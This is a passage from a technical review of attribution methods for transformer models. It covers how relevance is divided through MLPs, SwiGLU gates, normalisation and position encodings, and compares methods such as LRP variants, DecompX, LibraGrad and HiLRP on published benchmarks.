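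$$x_k\int_0^1 g'(ax)\,da = x_k\,\frac{g(x)}{x}$$

The average gradient between two points on a curve is the slope of the straight line joining them. Apart from numerical error, the methods therefore differ only in how they handle the biases, which Kobayashi and colleagues keep separate from the token parts.

DecompX works forward, and LRP and LibraGrad work backward. If they also treat attention and normalisation as fixed linear steps, the direction doesn't affect the scores, because the whole network becomes a chain of linear maps. It does affect how much computation is needed. A forward decomposition gives scores for every output, but Mehri and colleagues estimate that its computation and memory grow with the number of tokens. A backward pass explains one output and takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

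Jantsch and colleagues timed their backward method against DePass, a forward decomposition from 2025, on Llama 3.1 8B. On short factual prompts, the backward method took 5 seconds and DePass took 15. On longer reading-comprehension questions, the backward method took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452.

Arras and colleagues note that the 2022 LRP software for transformers lacked the identity rule. In code based on Gradient × Input, leaving out the rule means using the activation's ordinary gradient, which multiplies the relevance by 1.29 for a GELU unit with input 1 and by −0.52 for a unit with input −1. The 2022 results for CP-LRP are therefore evidence about its attention and normalisation rules, not about the identity rule.

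### Two tokens in one hidden unit

Conservation does not determine how to divide a hidden unit's output between tokens. For the unit that receives 3 from a and −2 from b, four methods give these answers:

| Method | Token a | Token b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope rule | 2.52 | −1.68 | 0.84 |
| Gradient × Input | 3.25 | −2.17 | 1.08 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.89 | −2.15 | −1.27 |
| Shapley values | 1.94 | −1.10 | 0.84 |

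Under leave-one-out, removing a leaves an input of −2 and an output of −0.05, so a's effect is 0.89. Removing b leaves an input of 3 and an output of 3.00, so b's effect is −2.15. By absolute size, a matters more under the slope rule, but b matters more under leave-one-out.

The order changes because GELU is nearly flat below zero. Removing a only reduces the output from 0.84 to about zero, while removing b raises it to 3.00.

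Both rankings are defensible because they measure different things. The slope rule breaks the output of 0.84 into a sum of terms, and a supplied the largest. Leave-one-out measures how much the output would change if a token were missing, and removing b would change it most. The leave-one-out scores cannot be shares of the output, though, since they add up to a negative number while the output is positive.

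Both methods give a positive score to a and a negative score to b, so a test that removes tokens in signed order would treat the methods alike. Their disagreement would affect a test that ranks tokens by absolute score.

Modarressi and colleagues object that leave-one-out understates the importance of words that carry the same evidence, such as the two adjectives in "The movie was great and amusing". The objection is fair, but the slope rule also misses contributions when a hidden unit is switched off.

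Suppose token a supplies 3 and token b supplies −6. The total input is −3, the output is −0.004, and the slope is only 0.00135, so a gets a score of 0.004 and b gets −0.008. Without b, the output would be 3.00. If this unit raises the logit, b has prevented a large increase, yet its score is close to zero. Leave-one-out gives b a score of −3.00, and Shapley values give 1.50 to a and −1.50 to b. The slope rule could therefore assign almost no relevance to a negation that works by switching off units, at least within those units.

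Shapley values also conserve the output, so they are a useful check on the rule. Kobayashi and colleagues compared them with Integrated Gradients on BERT-tiny, the smallest model in the family, using ten sentences of at most 15 tokens. Both methods gave similar estimates of how much each component changed the contribution maps. But these estimates are averages over many units and tokens, so individual tokens could still receive quite different scores. A larger test would be slow because each of the three Shapley implementations needed more than 15 minutes for a 15-token input, while Integrated Gradients needed less than a second.

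### Gated MLPs

The gated MLPs in many recent language models use SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_G)\odot xW_U\bigr)W_D$$

The matrix $W_G$ produces the gate, and $W_U$ produces the values that the gate scales. The slope rule handles SiLU, but the product of the gate and the values needs another rule.

If a hidden unit's gate receives 2, all from token a, and its value is 3, all from token b, the output is SiLU(2) × 3 = 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If either token contributed nothing, the output would be zero. With SiLU's slope held fixed, the gradient gives each token 5.28, for a total of 10.57. Mehri and colleagues prove that this doubling occurs whenever two complete functions are multiplied.

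They also prove that any two weights that add up to 1 restore completeness. LibraGrad and AttnLRP both use one half for each path, so a and b each receive 2.64. Holding the gate constant would also restore completeness, but it would give all 5.28 to b and none to a, the token that opened the gate.

GELU is also a product, x·Φ(x), but LibraGrad sends all the credit through x instead of splitting it equally between the two factors. Φ returns 0.5 when its input is zero, so part of its value doesn't come from any token, and multiplying its input by its gradient cannot recover its output. In SwiGLU, this multiplication recovers the output of both factors once SiLU has its fixed slope, so either one can carry credit.

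The equal split is still a choice. Kobayashi and colleagues state that their use of Integrated Gradients extends to SwiGLU. If the gate input g and the value both grow from zero together, the value path's share is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \mathrm{SiLU}(ag)\,da}{\mathrm{SiLU}(g)}$$

This comes to 44% for a gate input of 2 and 63% for −1. It approaches one half for large positive inputs, so the half-and-half rule is close to this alternative there but can differ noticeably from it elsewhere.

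Jantsch and colleagues varied the split in their method, which uses the output/input slope for the gate and gives the gate and value paths weights that add up to 1. On factual prompts, token scores were most faithful when 50% to 70% of the weight went to the paths that carry content (the attention values and the MLP's value path). Scores for individual attention heads and neurons were best at about 20%. They use 50% throughout as a compromise. These ranges summarise experiments on both attention and MLP weights, so they don't identify the best split for the MLP alone.

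With this setting, the method did better than DePass in all three of the paper's main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Each test removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, then subtracted the model's confidence without the top-ranked tokens from its confidence with only those tokens. A higher score is better. The method scored 28.1 against DePass's 16.3 on factual prompts, 74.8 against 59.2 on reading comprehension, and 30.2 against −15.8 on film reviews. These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the gate rule, because the method also passes part of the credit through queries and keys.

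In the AttnLRP paper's ablation on LLaMA 2, the rule for gated MLPs accounted for about half of the method's advantage over CP-LRP.

### How much the MLP changes the mixture

The MLP can change how much each token contributes to a position's representation, even though it moves no information between positions. In one of Kobayashi and colleagues' examples, "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", the MLP in BERT's last layer increases the contribution of "Tokyo" to the masked position.

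To measure such changes, they used the lengths of the parts to calculate one contribution map before each component and another after it. The size of the change is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps, so 0 means the order of the entries stayed the same. They tested two GPT-style models and 11 masked language models, including several versions of BERT, on Wikipedia passages and film reviews.

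On the Wikipedia passages, the MLP changed the map by an average of 0.21 per layer in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The largest changes were in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2. The MLPs often strengthened links between pieces of the same word or expression, such as "water" and "man" in "waterman", or "Marshall" and "Islands". One researcher classified these pairs by hand, so the categories are less certain than the measured changes. How often two word pieces occur together did not explain the pattern, since it had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.14 with the increases.

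The residual connection and the normalisation after it then undo much of the change. In most layers, the vector carried by the residual connection is more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so adding it pulls the mixture back towards its earlier state. (At that ratio, TokenTM's MLP factor would be below 1.003 for a 197-token image.) The normalisation reverses more of the change because its learned weights tend to shrink the few dimensions in which the MLP's output is largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of dimensions with the smallest normalisation weights, the measured effect of the MLP fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2.

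DecompX's ablation suggests that attribution methods lose more than a little by skipping the MLP, although the evidence above could suggest a small loss. Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX without the MLP and GlobEnc with it added. The table shows the average fall in the model's confidence (AOPC) when they masked the most important tokens, where higher is better. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, QNLI whether a passage answers a question, and HateXplain the detection of hate speech.

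| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with MLP | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| DecompX without MLP | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

Including the MLP improves DecompX's scores by 0.133, 0.102 and 0.066 on three datasets. On QNLI it makes almost no difference, and DecompX does slightly better without it on the accuracy version of the same test. GlobEnc gains no more than 0.035 from the MLP on any dataset.

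The difference between DecompX and GlobEnc may explain how these results fit with the cancellation. GlobEnc and the contribution maps of Kobayashi and colleagues record only the length of each part, but an MLP can turn a part towards or away from the direction the classifier uses without changing its length much. DecompX keeps each part's direction and uses it at the classifier. Consistent with this, leaving out the classifier hurts DecompX on every dataset, and more than leaving out the MLP does.

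The ablation shows that including the MLP with the slope rule is usually better than ignoring the MLP. Modarressi and colleagues did not test another rule, so the ablation doesn't show that the slope rule is the best one. When Mehri and colleagues replaced the slopes with ordinary gradients in one vision transformer, the results hardly changed.

ALTI-Logit, whose token scores omit everything that passes through the MLPs, provides evidence in the other direction. In the verb test described earlier, Arras and colleagues measured how often each method placed the subject among the two most relevant tokens:

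| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP with fixed attention weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 87% | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | 89% | 82% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 75% | 89% |

ALTI-Logit was best on both GPT-2 models. For the subject of a verb, attention may carry most of the relevant information. AttnLRP was far better on the Llama models, but its handling of the MLP may not be the reason, since the methods also treat attention differently.

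### Do the attention and MLP parts fit together?

Many methods explain attention and the MLP separately and multiply the results. Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, which *LIG* introduced in June 2026, checks whether this reproduces the effect of the whole layer. For each attention head h, it calculates the share $a_{ijh}$ of the head's output at position j that comes from token i, and the share $m_{hj}$ of the layer's output at j that comes from the head. The combined contribution is

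$$\hat c_{ij} = \sum_h a_{ijh}\,m_{hj}$$

LIG then applies Integrated Gradients to the whole layer at once and measures the distance between the two sets of contributions, each scaled to sum to 1. In this test, the "MLP" step also includes the attention output projection, the residual connections and normalisation.

The tests used BERT-base and 1,700 sentences. Even the best combination only approximates the whole layer. Its distance was 0.214, about the same as the 0.212 produced by moving 15 percentage points of credit from one token to another.

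This result depends on the baseline, the input where Integrated Gradients starts. The distance of 0.214 came from a baseline that set every token to the vector of the token being explained. With zero vectors as the baseline for the whole layer, the smallest distance was 0.769. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because changing the baseline also changes the contributions that the combination has to match. Within each comparison, the choice of baseline for the attention step mattered, while switching between the two best baselines for the MLP step changed the distance by about 0.001 at most.

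The residual connection probably explains much of the poor match with the zero baseline. The whole-layer calculation also starts the residual path at zero, so it can credit a token for what it carries forward itself. The product misses this credit because the MLP step holds the residual path fixed. When the baseline is the token's own vector, the token's own contribution is zero in both calculations, which removes this mismatch. The better match therefore applies only to contributions from other tokens.

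LIG also measures each step by the length of the change in its output, so the product doesn't reflect whether a token's contribution to a head points in the direction that the MLP uses. DecompX and the backward methods avoid this problem by keeping whole vectors and holding the slopes constant. Their attention and MLP steps combine exactly, but only because every step is linear by construction, and a switched-off hidden unit still passes on almost no credit.

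## Normalisation, position and changes of resolution

Relevance propagation in a transformer needs rules for more than attention and the MLP. Relevance also has to pass through normalisation, and some of it belongs to the signals that encode each token's position. In many newer image models, it also passes through layers that merge neighbouring patches. A method without a suitable rule for one of these steps can lose nearly all the relevance or multiply it several times, and the heatmap may still look normal.

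### Why relevance vanishes in normalisation

Suppose a token is (3, 4) and the model applies RMSNorm, which divides both numbers by their root mean square, 3.54. The output is (0.85, 1.13), and for simplicity the logit is the first of these numbers. Doubling the token to (6, 8) also doubles the divisor, so the output stays the same. Gradient × Input adds up the effects of increasing every number in proportion to its size. Since such an increase has no effect here, the scores must sum to zero:

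$$f(cx) = f(x)\ \text{for all } c > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_d x_d\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d} = 0$$

| Method | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Divisor held constant | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |

The second number gets a negative score because increasing it would increase the divisor and shrink the first output.

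LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, behaves in the same way, except that it adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues proved that, leaving out the learned scale and shift, Gradient × Input keeps only this fraction of the relevance:

$$\frac{\sum_i R(x_i)}{\sum_i R(y_i)} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total relevance remains. The individual scores can still be large, as in the table, so the heatmap isn't blank.

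BERT applies normalisation after every residual addition, so every path to the output passes through it. In the Vision Transformer, the residual path bypasses the normalisation inside each block, but every path still passes through the final normalisation before the classifier.

Mehri and colleagues proved a more general version. When a network divides one complete function by another, the numerator's share of relevance equals the output and the denominator's share equals the negative of the output, so the relevance cancels. Multiplying the two functions doubles the relevance instead.

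### Holding the divisor constant

CP-LRP and LibraGrad fix this by treating the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass. Normalisation then becomes a linear operation, and the scores add up to the output again. In code, this takes one instruction that blocks the gradient through the divisor. (Ali and colleagues' written formula averages over the tokens in the sequence, whereas a standard transformer averages over the numbers within each token. The instruction gives the right result for either.)

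As Nishankar and colleagues describe it, AttnLRP uses an identity rule for LayerNorm, so each input receives the relevance of the corresponding output. For RMSNorm, this matches CP-LRP and LibraGrad exactly. For LayerNorm, the result depends on whether the rule also covers the subtraction of the mean. For example, LayerNorm turns the token (3, 1) into (1, −1). If the logit is the first output, it equals half the first input minus half the second, so CP-LRP and LibraGrad assign 1.5 and −0.5. An identity rule for the whole operation would assign 1 and 0, which also add up to 1.

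Treating the divisor as constant also leaves out each input's effect on the divisor. In the RMSNorm example, removing the second number would raise the logit from 0.849 to 1.414, but that number's score is zero. CP-LRP similarly leaves out the inputs' effect on the attention weights, because it treats those weights as constant.

The tests support correcting normalisation. In Ali and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, the normalisation rule brought most of CP-LRP's improvement. Mehri and colleagues removed LibraGrad's corrections one at a time on EVA2-S, a small vision transformer with gated MLPs. They used FullGrad+, which adds up Gradient × Input maps from every layer together with the scores of the biases. Higher is better for both measures:

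| Corrections | Deletion score | Segmentation precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| All except attention | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| All except normalisation | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| All except attention and normalisation | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| All except the gated MLP's product | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| None | 48.0 | 51.5 |

Mehri and colleagues conclude that normalisation matters most, which is true for the deletion score, but the correction for gated MLPs matters slightly more for segmentation. The corrections also interact. Without the normalisation rule, adding the attention rule lowers the deletion score from 61.2 to 49.9, so a rule that conserves relevance at its own step can make the whole explanation worse when another step is uncorrected.

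### Relevance that belongs to position

A standard Vision Transformer adds a learned position vector p to each patch's content vector e, and the first layer receives the sum z. *Revisiting LRP* applies the epsilon rule to this addition, which gives position the share

$$R(p) = \frac{p}{e+p+\varepsilon}\,R(z)$$

for each number in the vector. If a number is the sum of 0.6 from content and 0.2 from position, and its relevance is 4, then content gets 3 and position gets 1. A heatmap that counts only content loses that 1. In DeiT, position received 16.75% of the relevance in the tiny model, 22.39% in the small one and 9.22% in the base one.

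A method loses this relevance if it continues to the pixels or reports only the content vector's share. Ali and colleagues measured conservation at the combined vectors, which already include position, so their measurement does not capture this loss.

Many language models, including LLaMA, use rotary embeddings instead. These have no position vector at the input. Every attention layer rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so the attention score depends on the distance between tokens. The method in *Revisiting LRP*, called PA-LRP, treats these rotations as extra inputs that can receive relevance. It applies AttnLRP's product rule to each rotation and assigns token i's position in that layer

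$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde Q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde K_i)$$

where Q̃ and K̃ are the rotated queries and keys. Each layer keeps its own position scores, so negative relevance in one layer can't cancel positive relevance in another. A token's final score is the sum of all positive content and position relevance.

That last step undermines the paper's claim of conservation. If a token has two relevance values, 3 and −1, its final score is 3 instead of their sum, 2, so the token scores no longer add up to the logit. The proof covers only the propagation before this step. It also assumes that the underlying LRP method conserves relevance, although AttnLRP's softmax rule lets a hidden bias absorb some of it.

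The equal split is also harder to justify for rotations, because it treats a matrix of zeros as the absence of position. A rotation by zero degrees would be a more natural choice, since it leaves the query unchanged.

The paper also constructs a small model whose output depends only on position, and shows that existing rules give every token a score of zero. However, the calculation leaves out the softmax. With the softmax, the attention weights would sum to 1. Since both tokens supply the same constant value, the output would then no longer depend on position. Existing rules may still miss positional effects, but this example doesn't prove that they do so in ordinary attention.

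### Does counting position help?

The language experiments either added tokens to an empty text or removed them from the full text. They measured the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better, and the squared error in the model's output, where lower is better. The position-only version leaves out the content scores.

| Model and test | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
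| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews, adding: area | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews, adding: error | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews, adding: error | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews, removing: error | 4.03 | 3.95 | 4.08 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple choice, adding: area | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple choice, adding: error | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
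| LLaMA 3 8B, next word, adding: area | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

PA-LRP usually improves on AttnLRP, though often only by a little, and it does slightly worse on TinyLlama when tokens are removed. The 51% reduction in TinyLlama's error that the paper reports is for the position-only version. The full method reduced the error by 39%.

The position-only scores come surprisingly close to AttnLRP's, but position alone doesn't necessarily explain the predictions. A rotation gets its relevance from a token's query and key, which also depend on the token's content, so the score can identify a word that matters because of its meaning.

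On DeiT, PA-LRP clearly helped when the least relevant pixels were removed first. The area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better in this test, rose from 52.2 to 55.0 for the base model, from 50.7 to 53.5 for the small model and from 43.8 to 50.1 for the tiny model. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, where lower is better, the base model improved from 10.8 to 9.9, but the tiny model worsened from 2.8 to 3.6. Mean IoU rose by 1.3 to 3.1 points. Position had the largest share in the small model, but the tiny model usually gained most.

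An ablation raises doubts about the cause of these gains. Removing the separate position scores for each layer lowered the area for adding tokens on LLaMA 2 from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. How PA-LRP combines its scores therefore matters at least as much as counting position. Keeping only positive relevance may explain part of the improvement, since clipping also helped Grad-SAM. The PA-LRP paper does not test this by applying the same positive-only sum to AttnLRP's content scores.

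### Models that change resolution

The standard Vision Transformer keeps the same grid of patches throughout. Hierarchical models shrink it progressively, and many limit which patches can attend to one another. Swin restricts attention to small windows that shift between layers, and its patch-merging layers combine each 2 by 2 group of patches into one. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention. EfficientViT replaces the softmax with linear attention, and MaxViT alternates between local and global attention.

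Without rules for these steps, an implementation must use ordinary gradients, which can inflate relevance as well as cancel it. To give a sense of scale from a standard transformer, CP-LRP has no rule for the gated MLPs in EVA2-S, and Mehri and colleagues measured its average completeness error on that model at 1,233, against 2.2 for AttnLRP. Repeated doubling of relevance at the gates is a likely cause, although CP-LRP also had large errors on some models without such gates.

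Nishankar and colleagues designed HiLRP to avoid writing new rules for every architecture. It sorts operations into four types:

| Operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, convolutions, patch merging | Divide relevance by each input's term, with extra weight for positive weights |
| Product of two input-dependent factors | Attention weights times values, linear attention | Hold one factor constant |
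| Normalisation or gate | LayerNorm, softmax, the divisor in linear attention | Hold the divisor or gate constant |
| Reindexing | Splitting into windows, shifting, joining vectors | Copy each relevance value to its original position |

If every step conserves relevance, so does any sequence of them. A new architecture built from these operations therefore needs no new derivation. *Always Keep Your Promises* has the same goal, and its method propagates relevance through the software's record of operations. The method processes each operation once all the relevance from that operation's outputs has arrived, and can record a step and postpone it if necessary.

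Patch merging concatenates four neighbouring vectors and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, so it is a reindexing followed by a linear map. PVT's reduction of keys and values has the same form. Where the neighbourhoods overlap, a patch receives relevance from every output computed from it.

For linear maps, HiLRP uses the gamma rule, which replaces each weight w by w + γ·max(w, 0) when dividing relevance. Suppose four patches contribute 1, 1, −1.5 and 1 to a merged value of 1.5, with positive inputs and relevance also equal to 1.5. The epsilon rule, HiLRP's setting of γ = 0.25 and a rule that counts only positive weights give different scores:

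| Rule | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.50 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.83 | −1.00 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Positive weights only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

Nishankar and colleagues checked the rules in a high-precision reference implementation, where seven kinds of attention conserved relevance to within 10⁻¹¹. They then compared HiLRP with AttnLRP on trained models, without adding rules to AttnLRP for the layers it does not cover. The table shows the relevance at the pixels as a multiple of the logit, averaged over 100 images. The ideal value is 1.

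| Model | AttnLRP without extra rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The zeros come from the normalisation problem described above. Software libraries often define several versions of a normalisation layer, and a rule attached to one may not apply to another. The program then runs without an error, but the relevance sums to zero. Before it starts, HiLRP checks that every normalisation layer has the rule, and it stops if one doesn't. The same problem affects cosine similarity, which doesn't change when a vector gets longer. HiLRP also holds the divisor in cosine similarity constant, which lets it explain how well an image matches a caption in CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

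HiLRP's totals also fall short, most of all on EfficientViT-B1, where the total is only 0.13 of the logit (the paper says one sixth, but this is closer to one eighth). Nishankar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the gamma rule in the patch embedding and early convolutions. Biases, the stabilising constant or some detail of the implementation are more likely causes, because the gamma rule as they define it conserves relevance apart from the effects of biases and the constant, as the patch-merging example shows.

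The choice of γ affects the results more than the theory suggests. On EfficientViT-B2, relevance grows sharply as γ approaches zero. The EfficientViT models need a lower γ of 0.05 for their convolutions. On Swin and PVT, conservation holds at every setting, but γ still changes which pixels the map highlights.

HiLRP also doesn't cover every architecture. MobileViT-v2 normalises over the whole image, so every location depends on all the others. Nishankar and colleagues tried holding the image-wide mean constant, but this made localisation worse without improving conservation. State-space models, which pass information along a sequence without attention, would need a fifth rule. The rule for deformable attention, which samples from learned positions, works in the reference implementation but hasn't been tested on a trained detector.

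### Many allocations add up

Conservation requires the patch scores to sum to the logit, but it does not determine how the logit is divided among the patches. For a 224-pixel image with 196 patches, it provides one equation for 196 unknown scores, so 195 of them can take any value. Giving every patch 1/196 of the logit satisfies conservation without showing which patches influenced the prediction.

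Requiring conservation at every layer rules out some allocations but still leaves many. The three patch-merging rules above all conserve relevance at the same step but disagree about whether the third patch opposed the output. Similarly, in the 2 × 3 × 4 example from You and colleagues, the two ways of bracketing the product give different shares that both add up to 24. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that many decompositions conserve relevance, and add that a faithful one should also approximate the original function as closely as possible.

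The total relevance preserved depends on what one counts. In an ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, while holding the attention weights constant kept 0.82. They call the first result a heuristic, not a true decomposition. Achtibat and colleagues would count as preserved the relevance that the softmax's hidden bias absorbs, because Bach and colleagues treated biases as additional units. On the base Vision Transformer, the softmax rule localised objects better than constant attention weights did, although it passed on less relevance.

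A map can also rank patches well without adding up to the logit. Multiplying every score by 3.08 changes the total but not the heatmap's pattern or the result of any removal test. A total far from the logit is still a useful warning that a propagation rule may be missing.

Mehri and colleagues' deletion tests show both the value of conservation and its limits. Averaged over the six vision models on which all the methods ran, LibraGrad's corrections raised the score of Gradient × Input from 29.1 to 44.1, where higher is better. The corrected attributions add up to the logit, apart from the biases' share. GAE and TokenTM, whose attributions are not designed to add up to the logit, scored 48.7 and 49.8.

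## Comparisons of the methods on the same models

Researchers who introduce a method usually also choose the models, images and competing methods, so results from different papers are hard to combine. Testing many methods under one protocol partly solves this problem. But these comparisons seldom isolate the effect of how a method treats the MLP, because methods that treat it differently nearly always differ in other ways too.

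### The LibraGrad benchmark

The LibraGrad paper of November 2024 compares GAE, TokenTM, DecompX and two LRP methods. It is still the main independent test of TokenTM, because none of the 2026 comparisons described below includes that method.

Mehri and colleagues drew 1,000 images from each of four datasets: ImageNet, a collection of difficult variants called ImageNet-Hard, the MURA set of X-rays, and photographs of pets. They removed the highest-scoring patches first, dropping their tokens from the input instead of painting over the patches, which avoids artificial black or grey squares. The score is 100 minus the area under the accuracy curve, so higher is better. The table gives the results for the base Vision Transformer, from the highest average to the lowest. "Corrected" means with LibraGrad's changes to the gradients. AttCAT weights each layer's Gradient × Input scores by attention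 and adds up the layers.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-Hard | MURA | Pets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad+, corrected | 63.1 | 87.6 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 62.8 |
| AttCAT, corrected | 63.5 | 87.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 | 61.8 |
| GAE | 58.2 | 81.3 | 30.0 | 44.1 | 53.4 |
| TokenTM | 56.8 | 79.3 | 28.0 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| AttCAT | 46.9 | 82.3 | 31.1 | 37.3 | 49.4 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 80.1 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 48.1 |
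| AttnLRP | 38.5 | 70.8 | 22.8 | 30.3 | 40.6 |
| Gradient × Input, corrected | 38.6 | 68.8 | 21.6 | 23.5 | 38.1 |
| DecompX | 37.8 | 67.7 | 21.6 | 22.5 | 37.4 |
| Gradient × Input | 34.4 | 67.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 37.0 |
| Rollout | 35.4 | 62.2 | 21.5 | 21.2 | 35.1 |
| CP-LRP | 33.3 | 64.1 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 33.9 |
| Random scores | 26.5 | 52.4 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 26.9 |

TokenTM scores below GAE on all four datasets, although Wu and colleagues had found it better on the same architecture with a different removal test. The average gap of 1.4 points is too small to show that TokenTM is worse. Mehri and colleagues report standard deviations of at most 0.1, but these can hardly include variation from the choice of images, because a single accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points. Still, TokenTM's token weights and MLP matrices brought no gain here. Mehri and colleagues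 also describe the two methods' maps as nearly identical, as expected if TokenTM's MLP matrices are as close to the identity matrix as its formula implies.

AttnLRP and DecompX follow the MLP in far more detail than GAE does, and they score much lower. It would be a mistake to blame the MLP for this. Both methods read their scores at the input, whereas GAE and TokenTM accumulate contributions from every layer, and the gradient methods show how much that matters. Gradient × Input and FullGrad+ use the same gradients, but the first reads them at the input and the second adds up the maps from all layers. With the corrections, the first scores 38.1 and the second 62.8. (FullGrad+ also counts the biases, but leaving them out cost only 0.2 points on another model.)

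In a standard Vision Transformer, corrected Gradient × Input is in effect CP-LRP with the epsilon rule for linear layers and the identity rule for activations. Corrected FullGrad+ is therefore close to this form of CP-LRP summed over layers. It passes relevance through the MLP and has the best score in the table, beating GAE by 9.4 points on average. AttnLRP or DecompX summed over layers would be a fairer comparison with GAE, but the benchmark doesn't include them in that form.

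### Whether the LRP settings explain the low scores

Arras and colleagues note that AttnLRP outperformed rollout and both methods by Chefer and colleagues in the paper that introduced it. In the LibraGrad benchmark, however, GAE, one of the methods by Chefer and colleagues, ranks above AttnLRP on the base Vision Transformer. The rule for linear layers may explain the difference, since CP-LRP did much better on that model with the gamma rule than with the epsilon rule in Achtibat and colleagues' tests.

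The LibraGrad paper doesn't state ε or γ when describing its experiments, so we have to infer the settings from the scores. Corrected Gradient × Input corresponds to the epsilon rule, and AttnLRP scores only 2.5 points above it. A well-chosen gamma rule should have produced a larger lead.

With the epsilon rule, CP-LRP should nearly match corrected Gradient × Input, but it scores 4.2 points lower on the base model, 11.5 points lower on FlexiViT-L and 8.6 points higher on DeiT3-H. DecompX, which should also nearly match corrected Gradient × Input, is within 1.6 points of it on every model except EVA2-S, which has gated MLPs. The CP-LRP software therefore probably used some other rule or setting, so the low LRP scores are weak evidence against relevance propagation in general.

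Scores from other papers also suggest that the implementation matters. On the base Vision Transformer, AttnLRP's Pointing Game score is 0.48 in the GradSkip paper, 0.78 in the HiLRP paper and 0.83 in the August 2026 benchmark. The images and test details differ, but a spread this wide makes any single ranking of AttnLRP hard to trust. Rerunning the LibraGrad tests with the gamma rule would show how much of the gap comes from the settings.

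### Other architectures and object outlines

Mehri and colleagues repeated the removal test on seven other models. They also measured average precision against outlined objects in 5,000 ImageNet-S images. The next table averages the six models on which every method ran:

| Method | Removal test | Precision on outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 31.3 | 42.6 |
| GAE | 48.7 | 56.4 |
| TokenTM | 49.8 | 57.3 |
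| AttnLRP | 42.0 | 52.8 |
| DecompX | 40.4 | 55.6 |
| GAE, corrected | 51.5 | 64.0 |
| TokenTM, corrected | 51.7 | 62.2 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.1 | 44.4 |
| FullGrad+, corrected | 62.6 | 70.6 |

TokenTM's averages are slightly above GAE's, but only because of BEiT2-L, where TokenTM scores 39.6 against GAE's 30.8 in the removal test and 56.0 against 47.9 on outlines. Without that model, GAE is ahead by about half a point on both measures. TokenTM is also ahead on EVA2-S and CLIP-H and behind on the other three. The gap on BEiT2-L probably comes from the weights in the attention layers, because the MLP matrices should have little effect.

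AttnLRP can also do far better or far worse than GAE depending on the network, even with the same propagation rules, and this is not visible in the averages. In the removal test on EVA2-S, AttnLRP scores 63.5 and GAE 40.7. On FlexiViT-L, AttnLRP scores 21.8, barely above the 19.2 for random scores, and GAE scores 53.0.

The gap between methods also depends on the order in which patches are removed. On DeiT3-H, GAE leads AttnLRP by 23.9 points when the most important patches are removed first (64.6 against 40.7), but by only 4.9 when the least important are removed first (85.7 against 80.8). CP-LRP is slightly better than GAE in the second test, at 86.1. Mehri and colleagues emphasise the first test because they want to identify evidence for the prediction. This choice favours GAE, which discards evidence against the prediction.

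The corrections raise most scores, but not all. They lower TokenTM's results on BEiT2-L on both measures, and they reduce the outline precision of a Grad-CAM variant on DeiT3-H from 60.3 to 46.7. They also help on MLP-Mixer, a network without attention that uses MLPs to exchange information between patches, which supports the view that attention is not the only source of bad gradients.

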